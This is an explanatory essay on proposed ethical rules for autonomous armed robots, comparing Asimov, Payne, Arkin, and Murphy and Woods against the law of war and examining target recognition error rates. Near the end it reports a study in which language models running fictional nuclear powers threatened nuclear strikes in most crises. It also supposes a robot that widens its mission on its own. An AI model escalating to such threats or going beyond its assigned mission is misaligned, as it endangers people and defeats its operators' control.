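# Ethical rules for autonomous armed robots: targeting, humane force, operator intent and self-sacrifice

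## What armed autonomous robots are and what the law of war asks of their users

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles. An autonomous robot that targets people raises harder questions, because no human approves each shot. Since the 2000s, roboticists, philosophers and military writers have proposed rules for such a robot about whom it may attack, how humanely it must use force, how it should interpret its operator's wishes, and whether it should let itself be destroyed to protect people. Most of these proposals build on the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

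An imaginary case helps distinguish the terms. An army has posted a tracked robot with cameras and a machine gun on a road to its supply depot. The operator, meaning the person who activated the robot and gave it its task, sits a few kilometres away and answers to a commander. Three people walk up the road. Two are farmers. The man beside them carries a rifle, and nobody in the army knows who he is.

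### Who selects the target

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. It defined machine autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control, once activated, for extended periods and at least in some areas of operation. By that definition, a machine can have a good deal of autonomy even if a person makes every decision to fire. Lin and colleagues counted the Predator, a drone that crews flew by remote control, as a robot because it handled some tasks, such as navigation, on its own.

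Governments and lawyers mostly define autonomy in weapons more narrowly, by the choice of target. Under the US Department of Defense's standing policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, uses nearly the same definition, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how such weapons work. Sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or speed. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the weapon. The user therefore does not know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when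 and where. This process does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts the landmine as a crude autonomous weapon, whereas the American directive excludes mines from its scope.

Whether the robot on the road is an autonomous weapon depends on how the army uses it. If the operator watches through the camera, aims at the rifleman and presses the trigger, the robot is a remotely operated weapon, like a piloted drone, even if software does the driving. If the operator marks the man on a screen and the robot then tracks him and times the shot, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, since a person picked the target. Homing missiles are also semi-autonomous if the crew launches them so that the seeker will most likely find only the targets the crew chose. Software that only flags the man as a probable fighter and leaves the rest to a soldier is a decision-support system,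 which the ICRC treats separately. The robot is an autonomous weapon if the operator activates it with a description, such as "armed persons on this road", and the robot matches the man to it and fires.

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a given model or "armed persons on this road". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes a borderline case: a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets.

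In public debate, people more often describe these weapons in terms of a decision "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human *on* the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene. Just Security roughly matches the first category to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The match is informal. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that American policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not require one. The directive asks instead for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much discretion to whoever decides what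 is appropriate. Supervision also depends on having time to act. An operator with a minute to study three people on a road can use it to decide whether to intervene, but two seconds before a missile hits a ship is usually too little time.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) found no generally accepted definition of armed autonomous robots in use across international forums. The UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). The American definition is under revision. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

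### What armed forces were using by late 2026

Air defence is the oldest and least disputed use of autonomous weapons. Warships carry radar-directed guns that fire on incoming missiles, and some armoured vehicles carry launchers that destroy approaching projectiles. The ICRC reports that militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that almost all of these weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene. The American directive exempts operator-supervised systems from a special senior review if they protect crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment.

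Practice is changing fastest with drones, largely because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and aircraft. A common solution is for a person to pick the target and for software to keep the drone on course during its final approach if the signal drops. Just Security cites earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets by hand, though the drones could adjust their flight after losing contact. Other weapons find their own targets. Israel's Harpy has hunted for radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia fielded in February 2025, as able to select and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report raised a similar possibility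 about Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes. Claims from an enemy's intelligence service and a disputed incident are weak evidence of what either system can do. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons are still generally used against objects, but the limits are loosening. In August 2026 its president and the UN secretary-general warned, in a statement that Al-Monitor (2026) reported, that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans.

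Ground robots lag behind. Lin and colleagues cited news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. Congress had set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, but the military fell far short. Armed ground robots have since been used in combat in Ukraine. In December 2024 the Ukrainian Khartiia Brigade reported an assault north of Kharkiv with ground robots and drones in place of infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. A robot that guards a road and selects human targets by itself would be more autonomous. Under the 2023 directive, the US military would need approval from three senior officials before developing such a robot and again before fielding it, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review for urgent military need.

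### The duties of the people who use them

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the ICRC regards the core rules as customary law that binds every state. The rules apply to people, and in the ICRC's view commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Since the operator on the road does not know who will set off the gun, the ICRC concludes that the operator has to assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and the whole period in which the robot is active. That includes strikes on the rifleman, the farmers and anyone who comes by later in that period. The ICRC reaches this conclusion by treating each strike as an attack that begins when the robot is activated, though it acknowledges that others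 date the start of an attack differently.

The principle of *distinction*, which writers on robotics usually call discrimination, governs the first decision: whether the man is a target at all. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that are not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military objective. The farmers are protected. The third man's rifle does not settle his status, because he could be an enemy soldier or a herdsman worried about thieves. In an ICRC example of how little outward conduct may reveal, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for profit remains protected, while one who steals them to help the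 enemy is a lawful target during the theft. Testing can measure how accurately software tells such people apart, but even a perfect image of the theft would not show the thief's motive.

If doubt remains, Article 50(1) creates a presumption of civilian status for people, and Article 52(3) does the same for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Slight uncertainty is not enough to trigger these presumptions. Under the ICRC's test, someone must assess whether there are sufficient indicators, in the circumstances, to warrant an attack. A rifle alone would be a weak indicator that a person on the road is a lawful target in a district where farmers carry weapons.

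If the man wears an enemy uniform, he is a lawful target until he is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. He can gain this protection within seconds by putting down his rifle and raising his hands, but the ICRC warns that a machine's sensors may register that movement much as they would a soldier shouldering his weapon to fire.

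He does not surrender, and the farmers are still beside him. Whether anyone may fire is now a question of *proportionality*. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) ban an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is judged by what a person could reasonably expect beforehand, not simply by the number of dead afterwards. A burst from the machine gun may well kill all three. The advantage of stopping him is small if he is a lone straggler and much larger if he is the scout of a raiding party about to reach the depot, but no treaty specifies how much advantage would justify a farmer's death. States also disagree about how broadly to measure the advantage, since some consider the attack as a whole rather than its separate parts. For a robot that stands guard for a month, it is not obvious whether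 the "whole" is this burst or the month.

*Precautions in attack*, under Article 57, apply both when the operator prepares the robot and in the minute before a shot. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the expected harm excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Precautions here could include warning by loudspeaker, firing a single aimed round instead of a burst, or waiting until the farmers have moved away.

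The last of these duties protects the rifleman even when he is a lawful target. Article 35(2) bans weapons and methods of a nature to cause superfluous injury or *unnecessary suffering*. It mainly affects the army's choice of weapons for the robot. Ordinary rifle ammunition is allowed, for instance, but a separate 1995 protocol bans lasers built to blind people permanently.

### Necessity, orders and double effect

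*Military necessity* permits the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, so long as the law does not forbid it. It gives no exemption from the duties above. If a burst unlawfully killed the farmers, the operator cannot defend it by arguing that the army badly needed the depot.

*Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise what it forbids. The commander of the road guard might order that nobody fires unless the other side fires first, or that the robot does not fire whenever a civilian is within 50 metres. Either order would rule out some shots that the law would allow. Orders like the second are much easier to turn into software than a legal term such as "excessive".

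Moral philosophers add another test, the doctrine of *double effect*. Put briefly, a foreseen harm may be permissible if it is neither intended nor used as a means, and the good achieved outweighs it. Shooting at the rifleman might pass this test despite a known risk to the farmers. But shooting at one of the farmers to frighten the rifleman into turning back fails, even if it works and fewer people die.

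## The proposed rules, from Asimov's laws to Payne's

Writers who propose rules for armed robots often start from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, usually to explain why those laws are inadequate. Asimov introduced them in a 1942 short story. As Roger Clarke reproduces them, the First Law says a robot may not injure a human being or, "through inaction", let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law" against harm to humanity as a whole and ranked it above the other three.

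The robot on the depot road cannot keep the First Law, because the army gave it a machine gun to injure people. Holding fire can also break the law. If the rifleman takes aim at one of the farmers, shooting the rifleman injures a human being, and doing nothing lets a human being come to harm. Unless the robot can block the bullet with its own hull, it breaks the law either way.

Peter Singer, a military analyst then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, argued in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009) that military buyers want the reverse of all three laws. They want robots that can kill and that don't take orders from just any human, since that would include Osama bin Laden. They also often buy robots so that they can lose them on dangerous missions, which a survival instinct would hinder. Singer also quoted Rodney Brooks of iRobot, the company that makes the Packbot military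 robot, who said that its robots did not have Asimov's laws because he did not know how to build them in.

Repairing the First Law by exempting enemy fighters would give enormous power to whoever defines the enemy. Asimov had already written a story about something close to this, in which, as Singer recalls, the robots recognise only members of one group as human and so commit genocide while following the laws. *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (The Register, 2007) reported a proposal by John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, that partly avoided the problem by letting robots attack other machines but requiring them to ask a human before killing people.

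### Payne's three rules

Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, accepted in *I, Warbot* (2021) that the robot would kill people, and wrote rules about whom it could kill and how. The book's title plays on Asimov's *I, Robot*. The rules take up little of the book, and one Goodreads reader complained that they appear only on the last six pages.

According to Andy Hedgecock's review in the Morning Star newspaper, *Killing machines have no moral compass*, Payne considered Asimov's laws irrelevant to machines designed for violence, because the laws exist to protect humans from harm. He also objected that they don't cover neural networks and other learning machines, which can behave in ways nobody anticipated. The second objection is fair, but Payne's three replacement rules don't answer it, because they are also sentences in English.

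Emma Salisbury's *Warbots* (2021), a review for the defence website War on the Rocks, quotes Payne's new rules in full. Under these rules, a warbot "should only kill those I want it to", and should do so "as humanely as possible". It "should understand my intentions, and work creatively to achieve them". It should also "protect the humans on my side", even if it has to sacrifice itself, but "not at the expense of the mission".

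Hedgecock misdescribes the protection rule as requiring the machines to preserve themselves without compromising their mission, a natural mistake for anyone with Asimov's Third Law in mind. Salisbury gives Payne's own words, and Asim Bakhshi's review on Goodreads (2022) independently describes a robot that protects its owner's side even if it loses its own "life". The two versions lead to opposite behaviour. If someone fires a rocket at the depot road while a soldier is standing behind the robot, the robot reverses out of the way under Hedgecock's version but drives into the rocket's path under Payne's.

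### Why Payne wrote rules instead of backing a ban

In August 2017, after 116 technology figures had signed an open letter about the danger of AI weapons, Payne (2017) put the chances of a ban at "slim to none" in *AI is coming to war, regardless of Elon Musk's well-meaning concern*. He expected even a tiny advantage in AI to decide battles, which would give every state a strong incentive to cheat. States would also struggle to agree on what counts as AI. The same algorithms can work in hospitals and in weapons, and inspectors would have nothing like a uranium enrichment plant to look for.

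Payne gave two illustrations in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute in New York. First, the pilot of an F-35 fighter pulls the trigger, but machine learning aboard the aircraft has already shaped what the pilot knows about the target. It is therefore not obvious which uses a treaty against algorithms in life-and-death decisions should ban. Second, a state that keeps humans in control of its weapons is only "one upload away" from having autonomous ones, and outsiders would see little sign of the change.

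The F-35 example is weaker than it looks, because a fighter whose pilot selects the target is not an autonomous weapon, however much software informs the pilot. The upload is a harder problem, because the road robot looks the same from outside whether the operator or the software picks its targets. Events since then have fitted Payne's pessimism. Iain Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, noted that the UN talks that ended in November without a treaty mandate had run for 13 years. But this is evidence only that states find it hard to agree on a treaty, not that they would cheat on one.

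Payne had given up on a ban. He argued that AI in combat is inevitable and that people should make it "as good as we can". His standards come largely from ordinary soldiering. Armies already expect accuracy and humanity from the people who kill on their behalf, and Salisbury reads the targeting rule as applying the same expectation to machines. She reads the protection rule similarly, since soldiers want to protect one another but the mission limits how far they can.

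The rule on intentions is meant to address what Salisbury calls the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, after the enchanted broom that keeps fetching water until the house floods. Payne told the Carnegie Council that a commander may change his mind while the robot is fighting, and may unknowingly pass on biases to it. He wanted a machine that "keeps checking back in with us if necessary". But he also compared delegation to a robot with "mission command", the army practice of leaving decisions to whoever is closest to the action. Asking permission before every move would defeat the purpose of that practice, and according to Salisbury, Payne acknowledged that he had not resolved this tension.

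He meant all of this for tactics. In the book he wrote that "Warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists" (quoted in Frank Hoffman, *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, 2023). This affects what "creatively" means. Payne used the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. Exploratory creativity searches the options within a given set of rules, combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity changes the terms of the search. Hoffman reports that Payne credited AI with the first two, but in Salisbury's account the apparent combining is only more exploring. Both reviewers agree that Payne thought machines of the time were incapable of transformational creativity. On that view, the road robot might find a firing position that nobody had thought of, but it would not conclude that the depot no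 longer mattered.

### What the wording covers

The targeting rule depends on who "I" is. Salisbury takes "I" to mean the robot's commander, and Bakhshi its owner. On the depot road it could be the operator, the commander above the operator, or the state that bought the machine, and they may disagree about whom to kill. Suppose the commander has ordered that nobody fires first, while the operator lost a friend that morning and wants the rifleman killed now. The rule gives the robot no way to choose between them. The rule improves on Asimov's Second Law because the robot no longer has to obey strangers. But the robot has to identify who is giving the orders, even after an enemy has captured the operator's console.

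Payne's rules don't mention law, civilians, surrender or excessive harm. If "I" want the farmers dead, a robot that kills them humanely has followed the targeting rule. An operator could realistically want everyone in an area dead. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes what was probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people, about two years earlier. Ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area that the user selects. Under Payne's rule, a user who wants everyone in a field dead permits the robot to kill any farmer there as well as the soldiers.

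A more charitable reading is that Payne assumes the user will obey the law. In the Carnegie Council interview, he speaks of uploading rules of engagement to the machine and describes a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. But his three rules don't require the robot to obey the law, and a robot that followed only those rules would have no grounds for refusing an order to kill the farmers.

The word "only" makes the rule stricter in one respect. The user does not want the farmers dead, so on a literal reading the robot may not fire a burst at the rifleman that would also kill them, however valuable the target. Proportionality would allow some such shots. Taken literally, Payne's rule therefore protects bystanders more than the law does, though it restricts the choice of targets less. One could stretch "want" to include deaths that the user merely accepts, but the rule would then lose its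 extra protection for bystanders and have no proportionality test in its place.

"As humanely as possible" could mean that the robot must make the most humane use of the machine gun already on its hull, or that the army must fit it with something less cruel in the first place. The phrase also governs only how the robot kills, so it doesn't clearly require the robot to try to keep the rifleman pinned down until soldiers arrive to capture him, even if it could.

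Asimov's First Law covers every human being, but Payne's robot has a duty to protect only "the humans on my side". That could include friendly civilians, but it leaves out a wounded enemy and probably two farmers who want no part in the war. The robot would then have no duty to shield the farmers or warn them to get off the road. The army that deployed the robot must take constant care to spare civilians, so the army would have to add its own instructions.

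Only the protection rule contains a ranking: the mission comes first, then the humans on the user's side, then the robot. Asimov put human safety above obedience, whereas Payne puts the mission above the lives of friendly soldiers. Armies ask soldiers to accept the same priority, but a sensible officer would not trade a soldier's life for a depot of spare boots, and the rule makes no allowance for how much a mission is worth. Payne also did not specify whether the mission outranks the limits on killing. "Only" sounds absolute, while "as possible" suggests that humaneness can give way. But every rule uses "should", where Asimov wrote "must" and "may not".

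Reviewers were more troubled by the rules' vagueness than by the missing law. Salisbury called the attempt brave and a good starting point for discussion, but thought it raised more questions than it answered, particularly about how anyone could code ideas such as duty and sacrifice for a machine. Hedgecock found the rules "far from reassuring". On the publisher's page, the strategist Theo Farrell, who has written with Payne, calls the rewriting of Asimov "quite terrifying". Franz-Stefan Gady of the International Institute for Strategic Studies praises three "simple but nonetheless effective" rules there and finds the case against a ban compelling. Both endorsements are used to sell the book, and it is hard to see how Gady could know the rules are effective without a robot that follows them.

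### Rules for the machine and rules for its makers

Salisbury's worry about code raises the question of who is supposed to follow these rules. Some are for the machine to apply, such as the order not to fire when a civilian is within 50 metres. The software estimates the distance, compares it with the limit, and blocks or allows the shot. Other rules are for people, such as a requirement to test the robot among farmers who carry rifles before sending it to a district with many such farmers. It is an engineer or a commander, not the robot, who can keep or break that requirement, and a court can question them about their decision.

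Payne phrased all his rules as duties of the robot. The targeting rule could work as a duty if the machine receives "those I want" as a target profile. "A warbot should understand my intentions" could not. When a robot misunderstands its operator, the failure is its designers' and the robot has not disobeyed anyone. The rule is therefore a specification for engineers, much like a requirement that a bridge carry forty tonnes.

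Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods of Ohio State University made the human duty explicit in their "Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" (2009). Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to humans in ways that suit their roles. The third requires designers to give the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and does not break the other two laws. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on CRASAR's rescue-robotics website, Murphy explained the interest in such laws by pointing out that a rescue robot has humans both behind it and in front of it. The robot on the depot road also has humans on both sides, with the operator behind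 it and the farmers ahead. But Murphy and Woods were not writing about weapons, and their laws do not cover whom a robot may shoot.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted the machine to apply the law of war. In the design he published from 2007 onwards, software blocks any shot that the law or the rules of engagement forbid, or that the robot's orders don't require. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes Arkin's own list of the "daunting problems" that remained, which included turning treaties and battlefield ethics into something a machine could reason with in real time, and making clear who was responsible for what.

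| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods | Arkin | Payne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | No human being | No rule | Only targets that the law and the rules of engagement permit and that orders require it to attack | Only those the user wants killed |
| **Manner of force** | None against humans | No specific rule; the people who deploy the robot must meet legal and professional standards | Choice of weapon and aim that keeps civilian harm low and proportionate | As humane as possible |
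| **Obedience** | To any human, unless the order would lead to human harm | Depends on each person's role | To orders within the law and the rules of engagement | To the user's intentions, which it pursues creatively |
| **Self-protection** | Required, after human safety and obedience | Required, with a smooth handover of control | Low priority; the robot can accept its own destruction | Gives way to protecting the user's side |
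| **Ranking** | Human safety, then orders, then the robot | Deployment standards and human roles, then the robot | Law, then rules of engagement, then mission, then the robot | Mission, then the user's side, then the robot; no stated rank for the limits on killing |

Arkin and Payne agree most on self-protection, since both are willing to lose the robot. They differ most on targets, because Arkin's robot must find both a legal permission and an order before it fires, while Payne's needs only the user's wish. An army could combine the two by letting the user choose only among targets that Arkin's software permits, but it would then have to solve the problems Arkin lists.

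### Later work

Payne has since moved closer to policy. He is a commissioner on the Global Commission for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, according to *Professor Kenneth Payne*, a profile by the British defence institute RUSI. His recent research is relevant to his assumption that machines would remain tacticians. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne called the results "sobering" in *Shall we play a game?* (2026).

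No lives were at stake in these simulations and none of the models controlled a weapon, so the 95% figure does not estimate what a warbot would do. But the study's subtitle attributes "sophisticated reasoning" to the models, while in 2021 Payne had called AI "a bit of a duffer" at strategy, "for now, at least". If a machine can reason about strategy, an instruction to "work creatively" allows far more than choosing a firing position. The robot on the road might decide that the best way to protect the depot was to provoke a battle somewhere else. Designers would now have to forbid this, because they could no longer rely on the machine's limitations to rule it out, as Payne once could.

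Two proposals from 2026 concentrate on people and institutions. Brennan Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, found a gap in American policy on how forces should use these weapons and proposed a framework with four parts: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. On the depot road, this would mean asking who certified the robot, who had the authority to activate it, what limits they set on its mission and who answers for the result.

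Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants rules that go beyond individual human intent. According to the Asser Institute (2026), the research centre in The Hague where he works, he argues that current treaty proposals leave an enforcement gap when a weapon operates without human control. Payne's targeting rule has the same gap because it depends only on what the user intends. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites three civilians whom an autonomous Russian drone killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If nobody wanted them dead, only the drone broke Payne's rule. Payne himself had doubts about blaming the soldier who switches on such a machine. He told the Carnegie Council that a tactical commander has not studied the algorithm, and he suspected that responsibility lay more with companies and governments.

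## Telling lawful targets from everyone else

Payne's targeting rule and the law of war both depend on someone being able to tell the rifleman from the farmers. The word "discrimination" covers four separate questions. The first is whether the man is holding a rifle or a hoe. The second is whether he is legally an enemy soldier or a civilian. The third is whether he has joined an attack or surrendered, since either changes whether the law protects him. The fourth is whether the operator meant to target him, since he may be a lawful target but not the one the operator meant.

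One of these judgments can be right while another is wrong. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the AI researcher Noel Sharkey gives the example of Israel's Harpy, a weapon that compares each radar signal with a database and dives on any radar that is not friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. People make similar mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children, according to Just Security. The Americans watching him correctly saw him putting containers into a car but misread what he was doing. A drone can also find a lawful target that its operator did not choose. If the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered, the drone may find a real enemy tank that was never part of that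 formation.

Most published accuracy figures concern the object alone.

### Wanted targets and lawful targets

Payne's rule has a robot kill only the people "I want it to kill", a group that can include people who are not lawful targets and leave out people who are. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served in a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scouting for the enemy arguably counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, so the law may well have allowed the soldiers to shoot her. None of them wanted to. A robot following Payne's rule on their behalf would have held its fire, while one ordered to attack every lawful target might have killed her.

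In the reverse case, suppose the road robot's operator sees a wounded enemy sniper lying in a ditch, unable to fight. The operator lost a friend that morning and wants the sniper dead. Payne's rule does not protect the sniper, even though the law does.

Arkin's design requires both conditions, which would save the girl and the sniper, but the robot would have to judge more things correctly before each shot.

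### Why an accurate recogniser can flag mostly civilians

Suppose a robot has 1,000 people in view, 20 of them fighters, and its recogniser catches 95% of fighters but wrongly flags 5% of civilians. It flags 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 28% of the 68 people flagged are fighters. If the robot fired at everyone flagged, it would kill those 49 civilians.

In general, if *p* is the share of people in view who are fighters, *d* the share of fighters the recogniser catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are fighters is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Catching more fighters hardly raises this share, since a recogniser that caught all 20 would still be right about only 29% of the people it flagged. Reducing false alarms raises it far more. For 95% of flagged people to be fighters, the recogniser can flag only one civilian for every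 19 fighters. One civilian in 980 is a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, roughly a fiftieth of the original rate.

The same recogniser does much better where there are more fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters | False-alarm rate needed for a 95% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% | about 0.6% |
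| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 5% |

Engineers call the remainder, 72% in the town, the false discovery rate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) judges detectors by this rate and the rate of missed targets. Because the false discovery rate depends on how common targets are, a test result is hard to interpret without knowing how common they were in the test. In *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a detector that listened for drones' radio signals missed 13 of 1,776 samples with a drone and raised false alarms on 14 of 384 without one. Over 99% of its alarms were correct, but 82% of the samples contained drones. If only one sample in 50 had contained a drone, about 36% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

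Recognisers usually produce a score, and the designer chooses how high it must be before the robot may fire. That threshold should depend on the place. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is a fighter after the robot has looked at him equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely a fighter is than a civilian to produce that evidence. In the town, the odds beforehand are 1 to 49, so to reach 19 to 1, or 95%, the evidence must be 931 times more likely from a fighter. Where half the people are fighters, 19 times is enough. An army that moves the robot from a trench line to a town must therefore raise the threshold, even though the camera and software are the same. With the higher threshold, the robot will fail to recognise more fighters.

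Some evidence does not help distinguish lawful targets from other people. Devitt gives the example of a person receiving help from Médecins Sans Frontières. The organization treats both civilians and fighters, so its help is no reason to believe that the person is one or the other.

How sure the robot should be before it fires depends on how bad each mistake would be. If killing a civilian is 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go, the break-even point is 95% certainty that the person is a fighter. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that robots can be more cautious than soldiers, who may die if they hesitate, because a robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure of a target. This is a good argument for a high threshold, and Arkin's governor includes a certainty threshold. The argument is weaker for the robot on the depot road, because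 a fighter who gets past may kill the people in the depot.

Under the legal presumption of civilian status, a robot must hold its fire when the probability that someone is a lawful target falls below the required threshold, though neither the presumption nor any treaty sets that threshold as a percentage. The presumption should also limit how far the robot can rely on the base rate, which is the share of people in an area who are fighters. Suppose 96 of the 100 people in a trench system are fighters. A robot with a 95% threshold could shoot anyone there on location alone, including the other four, who might be medics or civilians whom the army has forced to dig. The ICRC's test requires sufficient indicators for an attack, and it is hard to see how a location shared with protected people could be sufficient by itself. A sensible rule would require both a high overall probability and some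 evidence about the particular person.

A robot on guard for a month also has many chances to make a mistake. If there is an independent 5% risk of a false alarm each time a farmer passes, a farmer who passes 14 times has about an even chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, because a hoe that looks like a rifle to the robot one day is likely to look like one the next. The risk would then fall almost entirely on certain farmers, who would be in constant danger.

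Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that machine learning will always have some margin of error, and that this threatens armed forces' ability to make the distinctions the law requires. Human judgement also has a margin of error, so the two margins need to be compared in the place where the army wants to use the weapon.

### Sharkey's objections

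In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) called their inability to distinguish combatants from non-combatants one of the two most serious ethical concerns about robots. By 2012 Sharkey had divided the problem into three things robots lacked.

The argument about sensing is that robots can't distinguish people as the law requires. A robot must tell combatants from civilians, even in an insurgency, and recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. Its cameras, infrared sensors, sonars and lasers may establish that something is human, but little more. Sharkey saw little hope in face recognition, which at the time worked on still faces in laboratories, while British teenagers were evading surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

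Arkin replied that robots would eventually have a wider range of sensors than people, including radar that penetrates walls, and would combine more sources of information more quickly. The premise that sensors reveal little beyond a human shape is now outdated. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can distinguish 64 types of Russian military equipment, according to Frontliner's *AI soldier*. But this progress is in recognizing objects, and radar may find a man behind a wall without showing which side he is on. Better sensors should help most against armies in uniform, where appearance is a good guide to status, and much less against fighters who dress like civilians.

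Sharkey argues that nobody can program a computer to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever cameras it has, because the law does not define a civilian precisely enough. A computer can carry out only a procedure that someone has specified in enough detail to program. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

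Machine learning avoids the first premise, because a modern recogniser learns to identify a tank from thousands of labelled pictures and needs no written definition. But people have to supply the labels, and pictures often don't show what determines legal status. The ICRC's two weapon thieves, one stealing for profit and the other for the enemy, could look identical on video but need opposite labels. Learning works where a visible sign, such as a uniform, usually indicates status. Elsewhere Sharkey's conclusion still holds, though more for lack of evidence than for lack of a definition.

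The last argument, about **situational understanding**, is that even a machine that could always spot a uniform would lack the battlefield awareness and common sense that people use to decide who is a threat. Sharkey suspected, but did not claim to have proved, that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", and found no evidence that machines would ever match soldiers. Sharkey concluded that nobody could rely on such machines at that point.

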